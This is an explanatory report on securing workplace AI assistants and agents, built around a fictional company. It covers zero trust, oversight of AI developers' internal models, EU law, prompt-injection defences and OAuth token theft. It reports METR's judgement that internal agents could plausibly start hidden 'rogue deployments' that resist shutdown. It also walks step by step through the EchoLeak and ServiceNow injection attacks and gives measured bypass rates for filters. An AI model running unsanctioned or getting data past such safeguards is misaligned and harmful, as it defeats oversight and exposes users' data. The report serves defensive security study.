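Employees can now build AI agents by describing them or dragging boxes around a screen. Help Net Security's *How AI agents are turning security inside-out* argues that these no-code agents escape the review that companies give to ordinary software. A company may have thousands of automations connecting its finance, personnel and customer systems, and its security team may first hear of one after an incident. The article gives no figures on how common such incidents are, but the mechanism is plausible because the builder already has access to the data and sees the agent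 as a small personal tool, and the security team doesn't see it at all.

A single review before launch would not be enough. Help Net Security points out that two agents with identical settings can behave differently when they receive different data, and that rewording a prompt can change an agent's actions as much as rewriting code would. The article recommends monitoring agents while they run and giving them narrower permissions than human users. Narrower permissions make agents less useful, and employees will complain, but they limit the damage when an agent misunderstands a task. An agent could spoil 3,000 invoices overnight, while a clerk might spoil three before asking for help.

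### The dispute over trusting the network

Under the older *perimeter* model, a company puts its defences at the edge of its network. Firewalls keep strangers out, and machines largely accept requests that come from inside the network. This is cheap and easy to understand, but an attacker who gets past the edge can often move from one machine to the next with little resistance.

The alternative is *zero trust*, which NIST set out in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020). A request's network location is not a reason to trust it. One component decides whether to allow each connection, based on the user's identity, the device's state and the company's rules. Another sits between the user and the resource and enforces the decision. Each permission covers only one resource for one session.

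Under the perimeter model, the personnel drive in the salary leak accepts the assistant's request because it comes from a company server. Under zero trust, the drive also checks which employee the assistant is working for. Location is an especially poor basis for trusting an AI assistant's requests, because one trusted server passes on requests from the whole workforce. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) warned of a version of this problem, in which an attacker might induce a software agent to do something the attacker had no right to do.

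Zero trust has drawbacks that its supporters can understate. Old applications may not be able to check identities for every session, and if the component that decides on access fails, everyone's work stops. Zero trust also can't tell an honest employee from a thief with the employee's credentials, as NIST acknowledges. A firm with 20 staff and one server may reasonably spend its money elsewhere. But zero trust doesn't require removing the firewall, and most organisations will use both for years. The disagreement is over whether being behind the firewall should be enough to get access, and it shouldn't be enough for an AI system that can read sensitive documents or take actions.

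### Baseline controls for an internal system

Six controls cover most of the failures described so far. The last column shows how they apply to the first stage of Tarnbrook's assistant, when it reads only the handbook.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Tarnbrook's handbook assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Named accounts | Several people share a login, or a former employee keeps access | Staff use their normal company login, which stops working on the day they leave |
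| Permission-aware retrieval | An employee receives text from a document that they can't open | The index contains only the handbook, which all staff may read |
| Network segmentation, which divides a network so that each machine can reach only what it needs | An attacker who takes over one server moves on to others | The server can reach the login service and the handbook, but not payroll or project files |
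| Egress denied by default | Malicious software, or a manipulated model, sends data out | The server can't open connections to the internet, and engineers bring in updates through a separate machine |
| Logs tied to a person or agent | Nobody can establish who asked for something or which agent acted | Each entry records the employee, the question, the passages retrieved and the answer |
| An inventory and an owner | A forgotten or unapproved system runs without repairs or review | An entry lists the model, its data and the manager responsible for it |

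These controls are easy to add at this stage because the assistant does so little. Permission-aware retrieval has no effect yet, since everyone may read the handbook, but it is worth building now. Employees will soon ask for more documents, and an engineer in a hurry could connect the whole drive in an afternoon.

Employees will ask the handbook assistant about sick leave, pregnancy and how to complain about their manager, so a complete log of its conversations is sensitive. Tarnbrook should let very few people read the log, and should delete old entries on a fixed schedule.

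If Tarnbrook later adds agents, each should have its own account, and the log should also name the person who gave it the task. Otherwise, the finance clerk's agent would appear in the log as the clerk, and an investigator couldn't tell which of them had changed an invoice.

### AI developers' own internal systems

The companies that develop the most capable models face more serious versions of the same problems. Research on their *internal deployment* also covers staff-only systems that read the web or use outside tools, which would be hybrid under the four tiers.

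Kwon and Casper describe several differences between internal systems and customer products. Developers often use "helpful-only" models, trained to comply with any request. The systems may read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Some employees can rewrite the instructions that govern a system's behaviour, and one system may direct others with little human supervision. Public products attract user complaints, journalists and independent researchers, but outsiders learn about an internal system only if the company chooses to disclose something.

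Companies have good reasons to use weaker safeguards internally, since they control the environment and know their users, and their researchers need an unfiltered model to find out what it can do. But this means trusting staff because they are inside the company, much as perimeter security trusts machines because they are inside the network. That trust fails to protect the company if one employee is malicious or the model itself misbehaves.

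Developers usually have their newest models internally before they release them. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release, and that Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for about six weeks before announcing it. They expect that developers may hold back models that speed up AI research, to avoid helping competitors. That would widen the gap between the models that exist and those outsiders can examine.

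It has been hard to establish how carefully developers check these systems. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that companies could apply little scrutiny, but acknowledged that there was no public evidence either way. Some evidence emerged in 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission, but not to make it highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down.

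"Plausibly" means this is a judgement about what could happen. METR did not report finding a rogue deployment, but it expected that such deployments could become substantially more robust within months. The terms of the study also favoured the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and each could redact private details. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. This makes its finding of some risk more credible than the same finding from an organisation with an interest in alarming people, but it also makes the report a weaker guide to what the companies would rather keep private.

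### Risk reports and embedded assessors

One proposed remedy is for developers to report regularly on the risks of their internal systems. California's SB 53 requires a version of this, as will New York's RAISE Act when it takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send regulators a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

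Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for safeguards. Developers must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper found no definition of that word. Regulators get summaries without the underlying test results, so they can't check whether the summaries are accurate.

Delaney and colleagues want a fuller report each time a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, in which the developer would have to argue that this use is safe. Evidence about an agent's means would come from tests of its abilities. Evidence about motive would include records of past misbehaviour and "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. For opportunity, the developer would list the agent's permissions and show how well the monitoring works. Stix and colleagues would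 add access levels within the company based on need, and a dedicated board to oversee internal deployment.

A company's report on itself still depends on the company being honest and knowing where to look. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) therefore propose giving independent evaluators access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. They compare these evaluators to the inspectors who work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers.

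Two trials suggest that the idea can work on a small scale. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

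The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Developers could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely embarrass them. If a developer ignored a serious problem, the evaluators could take it to the board and eventually to a government body.

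Developers have reasons to hesitate over admitting on-site evaluators, who may see trade secrets unrelated to their work and take up busy engineers' time. Vetting, supervision and a waiting period before evaluators join a competitor would reduce the risk to trade secrets. A harder problem is that the scheme is still voluntary, so a developer can restrict access just when evaluators most need it. Agreeing terms in advance would help only if breaking them had consequences.

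### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act gives regulators firmer powers, but it is partly uncertain whether the Act applies to internal systems. The main argument for including them is that the Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying it "for own use". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* identifies three other grounds for including them. The Act covers organisations in the EU that use an AI system under their own authority, and foreign ones if the system's output is used in the EU. It also covers companies that place a system on the market, which could include making it available for use in their own business, although that stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

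If Tarnbrook let an office in Dublin use its handbook assistant, the Act would therefore probably apply. This would change little, because the Act doesn't impose duties on every system it covers. When the European Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

The harder cases involve developers of general-purpose models, which have separate rules that apply once a company places a model on the market. Article 2(1)(a), which sets out the providers that the Act covers, mentions putting systems into service but doesn't mention putting models into service. Recital 97, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, partly fills this gap by treating a model as on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided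 that those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, so the Act appears to apply to the most capable internal models.

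A developer could still argue otherwise, because the same recital excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could also invoke the Act's narrow exception for scientific research, since the Act doesn't define "scientific research and development". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* borrows a test from EU chemicals law, under which scientific research happens on a small scale, in controlled conditions, and doesn't aim at a product. That test would exempt a small model that researchers deliberately made deceptive to study deception, but not a model that helps engineers train the next commercial product.

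Both halves of the test have weaknesses, because scientific research can be enormous in scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and pure research may later improve a product. The European Commission's guidelines take a fairly broad view of which internal uses count, but its *General FAQ* says that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

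On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its new powers, which include demanding access to a model and fining its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers on an internal model only if it knows about the model. Kwon and Casper point out that developers owe regulators a detailed report only when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of the developer's safety procedures, and they may learn what the model can do only after a serious incident.

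## Hybrid systems: outside content that the model reads

Tarnbrook's assistant became hybrid when it began to read company email. If an employee asks for a summary of the week's email, a supplier's quote, a newsletter and a job application all reach the model, though none of the senders can log in to the assistant. A firewall doesn't help, because the company wants the email to arrive. An attacker can steal data with hostile text alone. Connections also bring other dangers, such as stolen connector credentials and malicious tools.

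### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

Programmers prevent SQL injection with a *parameterised query*. Suppose a website asks for a surname and looks it up in a database. The program sends the database a command with a gap for the surname. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it treats whatever the visitor typed only as a surname to look up.

A prompt has no such gap, because the assistant's software joins the employee's request and the email into one sequence of text. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore instructions inside them, but this only makes the model more likely to respect the markers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to SQL's strict grammar, which lets a database tell code from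 data in a way that ordinary language does not allow. The paper cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation between instructions and data.

Some tasks would be hard to protect even with a perfect separation of instructions from data, because the user wants the model to act on what it reads. If an employee asks an agent to pay an attached bill, the amount and the payee have to come from the bill. If she asks it to do everything on a to-do list, the instructions come from the list, so a filter that removed every instruction would also remove the task.

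David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can't fix this flaw in a language model. SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, because developers had built databases into websites without protecting them. He fears that companies are repeating this mistake with AI.

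### EchoLeak: from an email to stolen data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that they could make it leak confidential data by sending an employee one email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct it in detail. In outline, it has six steps:

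1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. Microsoft's injection classifier misses them because they appear to address the human reader.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search retrieves the attacker's email along with confidential material.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes confidential details into a web address, which it includes in its answer. Copilot has a filter that removes outside links, but the filter doesn't recognise the way this one is written.
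4. The answer presents the address as a picture, so the employee's software tries to load it immediately. Nobody has to click on anything.
5. The software loads pictures only from approved sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, will fetch content from other addresses, and the request goes through it.
6. The request reaches the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address.

The permission check that protects Tarnbrook's salary file would not have prevented this attack, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read and then sent it to someone else. Three other safeguards (the classifier, the link filter and the list of approved sites) each had a gap, and without all three gaps the attack would have required a click.

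Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published its advisory on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no real attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" refers to the product, since no criminal is known to have used it to steal anything.

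*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of this sort in Copilot, from February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link. The user still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

A later attack, ShadowLeak, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own network and computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no evidence of victims. These cases are good evidence that an attacker can use an email to steal data from a professionally defended product, but we can learn little from them about how often criminals try.

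### ServiceNow: a ticket that recruits other agents

Hostile text can also reach one agent through another. ServiceNow sells help-desk software, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents that sort tickets or edit records. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, set up an account that could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, then filed a ticket with instructions in its description. When an administrator asked a fairly harmless agent to categorise the ticket, that agent passed the instructions to a more powerful one, which opened a restricted ticket and copied its contents into Costello's ticket.

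ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records out of the company.

The attack worked because the agents had the privileges of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. David C recommends the opposite rule, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder has authorised. Default settings also contributed, because agents that a company deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined one team, and each could find and call on the others.

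ServiceNow told AppOmni that this behaviour was intended, and it changed its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that the company planned no other changes. ServiceNow's reply is partly defensible, since customers want agents to cooperate and can change the settings. But many administrators never change a default, and The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello's warning that these settings are easy to overlook. A safer default would put each agent in its own team until somebody chose to group it with others.

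AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its main advice doesn't require the product. It recommends keeping powerful agents in separate teams from agents that read tickets, and having a person approve any action that edits records or sends email. Costello's test was technically an insider attack, because he needed an account. But many help desks turn incoming emails into tickets, and there the same instructions could presumably come from anyone.

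### Two rules about dangerous combinations

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three things that an agent should not have together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can hide an instruction in the content that makes the agent collect private data and send it to the attacker. In the EchoLeak case, Copilot had all three and could send data out through an image's address. Willison observes that vendors usually fix such flaws by closing the way out. Users who combine tools from different vendors don't get this protection, because no single vendor sees the whole combination.

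Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) develops the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without approval from a person or another reliable check. Meta's property C is broader than Willison's equivalent because it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment.

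This difference matters at the second stage of Tarnbrook's assistant, which reads staff email and books travel. The assistant has private data and untrusted content, but it's less obvious whether it has the third part of the trifecta, a way to send data out. It can't send email, but an attacker could still get data out if its answers load images from outside sites, or if a booking form has a notes field that outsiders can read. If the engineers closed both routes, the assistant would pass Willison's test, yet a hostile email could still make it buy 50 tickets to Aberdeen. It would fail Meta's rule, which also counts actions that change something, such as buying a ticket.

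Tarnbrook could comply by removing any one of the three properties.

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | What Tarnbrook loses |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | It reads only text that colleagues wrote | Hotel confirmations, client emails and most of the reason for connecting the mailbox |
| B: private data and sensitive systems | It works without staff mailboxes or the company travel account | Nearly everything the assistant is for |
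| C: unsupervised outside actions | It drafts bookings for an employee to confirm, and its answers load no outside pictures or links | A few seconds per booking |

Removing C is the best choice here, and Meta suggests something similar for its example of a travel assistant. Removing A is harder than it looks, because a colleague may forward a stranger's email. The software would have to check who wrote each passage, not just who sent the message.

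Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram of the rule, which labels every pair of properties "Safe". That label is too strong, because the recruiter's system that reads CVs may have only A and B, but a candidate's hidden text can still get the wrong person an interview. Meta concedes in its article that the rule also doesn't address misinformation in an agent's answers, or an agent's own mistakes.

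The rule also applies to only one session at a time. If an agent reads a malicious web page, saves a note, and reads that note in its next session, the attacker's text enters a session that seemed to contain no untrusted content. An owner would have to treat the note as untrusted too.

Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, objects that asking a person to confirm actions only moves the burden to users, who handle it badly. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, worries that the rule would make agents less useful, since many of the jobs companies want them to do involve customer records, incoming messages and replies. Meta accepts that some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, won't easily fit the rule. Despite these objections, the rule still works for finding dangerous designs, though it is weaker as evidence that a design is safe.

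### How training and filters do against adaptive attackers

A model or filter designed to resist injection may not be enough to replace these restrictions. Many such defences do well against a fixed list of known attacks, but adaptive attackers, who revise their text until it works, are much harder to stop.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most demanding tests so far, run at Google DeepMind. It used 100 artificial scenarios in which a model completes a task with tools and the last tool result contains the attacker's text. In one, the model is booking a tutoring session and the attacker wants it to record someone's blood pressure. Sixteen attacking agents, in eight teams, shared notes and had up to 320 tries per scenario.

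Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which also powered the attackers, resisted the attacks in 66 of the 100 scenarios. The other six models, including Kimi K3 and three older Gemini models, resisted in one to ten. Argon's 34% failure rate here compares with 2.3% in Gray Swan's public tracker, which allows only 15 attacks.

The test was harsher than real conditions in some ways. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google normally runs around its models, and the attackers received a score after every try, which someone sending emails to Tarnbrook would not. The goals were deliberately harmless because the test was meant to show whether a model obeys a stranger at all, so a model that records a blood pressure reading might still refuse to send out a password.

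However, today's results may overstate how well models will resist better attackers. Argon resisted in every scenario when weaker Gemini models ran the attack with a limit of 150 tries, but the figure was 87 when Argon itself ran it.

Filters also do badly against adapted attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using an attacking program that received only the success or failure of each attempt and had just six rounds of revision for each target. PIGuard, an injection classifier, stopped every fixed attack on the small model GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. For another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

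PIGuard did much better when the user's request was precise. Adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request named the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when it let the content determine the action. When the request is vague, an attacker can write the injection as ordinary data, such as another item on a to-do list, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands won't find any. Employees are unlikely to spell out every detail, because they use an assistant to avoid that work.

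*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this kind. It covered 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard was among the more resistant defences, with an attack success rate of 71%. In a public contest, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded on all of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for an automated search.

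Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and their automated attack on the filters could see each filter's confidence score. They warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because the tests differed. Their results imply that a developer's report that known attacks almost never succeed is poor evidence of safety, but not that 90% of real attacks get through.

Filters remain useful against lazy attackers, who probably send most of the hostile text on the web today. But they cost money and also keep agents from finishing some ordinary work. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by between a quarter and a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

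### Designs that restrict what the system can do

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions and to design the rest of the system so that little harm results. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads.

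Suppose a Tarnbrook employee asks the assistant to find her hotel's address in her email and send it to her colleague Priya. Under CaMeL, the work would go like this:

1. The planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program: find the hotel's email, extract the address, send it to Priya.
2. The reading model receives the hotel's email and has no tools. It returns one value, the address.
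3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels the address with where it came from.
4. Before the software sends anything, it checks the labels against fixed rules. One rule might be that text from outside the company can never decide who receives a message.

If the hotel's email contains hidden instructions to send the whole mailbox to an attacker, they may influence the reading model, but it can't add a step to the program. The worst it can do is return a false address. Priya might then go to the wrong hotel, which is much less serious than a stolen mailbox.

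The rules in step 4 matter as much as the two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL's tests with and without these rules. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against agents using the model MiMo-v2.5. In two other trials, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planning model wrote a program that carried out whatever the file said. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

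Studies disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. In its developers' own test, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used nearly three times as much text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective of their ten defences overall, but that it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement, since the developers' figure comes from o3, which plans better than GPT-4o-mini.

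Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks each tool call against a list of what the current task should need, so an agent that is summarising a calendar can't send money. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% with no defence. Progent reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent on a small open-weight model, where it cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they acknowledge that it may have been weak. Progent also had greater drawbacks here than in Ma and colleagues' tests. The agent completed 27.1% of tasks under attack instead of 45.2%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

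*INFUSE* (2026) is the main contrary evidence. It tested Progent and a CaMeL-style control on five models and found that neither clearly reduced successful attacks, while a defence built into the model did help. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by about two thirds or more on three of the four models measured. Both controls were versions that worked at the command line, and *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to those versions. This may explain the results, because one command-line tool can read, delete and send almost anything, so a rule that permits the tool permits a wide range of actions.

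On balance, restricting actions looks like the better foundation. A rule against outside payments applies however an attack is worded, whereas a filter has to recognise every possible wording. The advantage may be smaller than measured, though, because nobody has yet attacked these designs with the resources that Nasr and colleagues used against filters. Restrictions also can't stop an attack that stays within them. If Tarnbrook's assistant may book any hotel under £150, an attacker can still use a hostile email to choose which one it books.

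### Four controls and their costs

**Labelling sources** is the easiest control to add. The software marks outside text before the model reads it, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside the marks. Microsoft found that this makes injections harder, but adaptive attacks beat spotlighting, one such method, more than 95% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Labels protect better when ordinary software enforces them, as in CaMeL, but they still have to be correct. If an employee pastes a paragraph from a stranger's email into her own request, the software will label the stranger's words as hers.

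**Separating reading from acting** means that the part of the system that reads outside text has no powerful tools. Tarnbrook could do this without all of CaMeL, by using one agent that can only summarise email and another that books travel and sees only what the employee types. This is less convenient, because the employee has to copy the dates across herself. If the summarising agent passed them on automatically, the engineers would need to restrict the message to a fixed form, such as two dates and a city, so that it couldn't carry instructions.

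**Allow-listed destinations** limit where the system can send data. Tarnbrook could let the assistant contact only the travel supplier, and stop its answers from loading outside images. Someone has to maintain the list, and employees will complain about missing images and links. As EchoLeak showed, an approved site can pass data on to an unapproved one, so engineers should check what each site on the list will do with a request. When a vendor runs the agent, as in ShadowLeak, the list has to apply on the vendor's servers, because the traffic doesn't pass through the customer's firewall.

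**Human approval** can stop an attack that has passed every other control, and nearly every scheme in this area uses it as a fallback. Its weakness is *approval fatigue*, the habit of clicking "yes" without reading after hundreds of harmless requests. Meta and Narisetty et al. both mention the problem, but neither gives a measured rate for agents.

People stop paying attention to approval requests because they so rarely see a malicious one. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Tarnbrook's 2,000 employees handles ten requests a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The company will receive two malicious requests a day, but a typical employee will see one only about every four years. Almost nobody will have any practice at spotting them, and an attacker can make them look routine.

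Developers are under pressure to ask users for approval less often. Willison reports that Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default for several types of subscription. In this mode, its coding agent Claude Code works with fewer interruptions. Fewer requests could improve security if users give the remaining ones proper attention and the software that decides which to skip is hard to fool.

Tarnbrook could let the assistant search for trains and hold seats without approval, and require a person's approval only when it spends money. The approval screen should take the traveller's name, the route and the price directly from the booking system. If the model writes these details instead, a hostile email that has manipulated the model can also mislead the person approving the booking.

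## Hybrid systems: suppliers, connectors and credentials

A thief who stole the credential that Tarnbrook's assistant uses at the travel supplier could buy tickets with Tarnbrook's money, even if no hostile email ever fooled the assistant. The connector's maker may keep a copy of that credential on its own servers. When a system connects to other companies, its security depends partly on those companies' security, and its owner can't repair their software or vet their staff.

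Attackers can steal the credentials a supplier stores. A tool can be malicious from the start or become malicious after the owner approves it. A supplier can also leak or misuse company data, and its service can fail or change without warning.

### How a connector gets and keeps access

Many connectors use a standard called OAuth, which lets people give a program access to an account without giving it their password. Suppose Tarnbrook buys a ready-made connector from a software company, and its travel manager links it to the booking system:

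1. The connector sends her browser to the travel supplier's login page, with a list of the permissions it wants. Each permission is a *scope*, such as "search fares" or "buy tickets".
2. She logs in and approves the list. This step is the *authorisation*.
3. The travel supplier issues the connector an *access token*, a long string of characters that stands for her approval, and usually a *refresh token* as well.
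4. The connector attaches the access token to each request. The travel supplier checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and has the right scope.
5. When the access token expires, often after about an hour, the connector uses the refresh token to get a new one. The travel manager doesn't have to do anything.

The connector can repeat step 5 for months, until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes it.

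Most of these tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them. The travel manager already passed the password and phone code checks in step 2, so a thief who steals the token doesn't need to pass them again. Changing her password may not cancel the token. Some services instead use an *API key*, which also works for any holder and often has no expiry date.

### Stolen credentials

A company that makes connectors holds tokens for all its customers, so one break-in can expose hundreds of organisations. This happened in 2025 to Salesloft, whose Drift product runs AI chatbots on company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records.

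Attackers had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*. They then got into Drift's cloud servers and took customers' OAuth tokens. Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys to other systems. They didn't need a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens were valid. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens.

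Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen's figure of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected. The true number of victims is probably between the two.

The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email connector and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that the tokens gave access only to accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, not to a company's other mailboxes. This narrow access limited the damage from the theft.

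A company can also be exposed through a supplier it never chose. In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began at Context.ai, which makes an AI office suite. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) quotes both companies' statements. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but one of its employees used the product and had connected it to a work Google account. An attacker used a stolen OAuth token to take over that account and moved from there into some of Vercel's internal systems. The attacker obtained credentials belonging to a "limited subset" of Vercel's customers, who had probably never heard of Context.ai.

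The Hacker News (2026) reported that a seller using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters asked $2 million for the Vercel data. Trend Micro's timeline lists the sale as unverified.

Thieves also want credentials for AI services, because they can use or resell the computing power. OpenCode Console stores its users' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An attack on 16 October 2026 may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Some users found unauthorised charges ranging from a few hundred dollars to more than $1,000. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) quotes a security executive who recommends a separate key for each project, with a spending cap that the AI provider enforces. Big firms could lose much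 more. In Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*, the research group Unit 42 describes companies that lost millions of dollars before they discovered the theft.

### Two tokens for one travel account

Suppose a thief copies the token for Tarnbrook's travel account at 6 pm on a Friday, and nobody notices until 9 am on Monday. The harm depends on the kind of token the connector used.

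| | Broad, long-lived token | Narrow, short-lived token |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Everything on the company's travel account | Search fares and hold seats for one employee |
| Expiry | None | 15 minutes |
| Data the thief can read | Itineraries and passport details of 2,000 employees | One employee's planned trip |
| Money the thief can spend | The account's full credit limit | None, because each purchase needs a separate single-use token |
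| Time available to the thief | 63 hours | At most 15 minutes |

A token's expiry limits how long an attacker can use it, and its scope limits what they can do with it. An attacker's program could download 2,000 passport records within 15 minutes, so a short expiry alone would not protect the records. If a token never expired but could only hold seats, an attacker could keep holding seats for months but could not use it to read the records.

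Giving an access token a short life offers little protection if the thief also takes the refresh token and whatever credentials the connector needs to use it. Tarnbrook could keep these on a separate server and give the assistant only access tokens. Even then, short expiry would work best against someone who copies a token once and leaves, because an attacker who stays inside the connector could collect each new token as it arrives.

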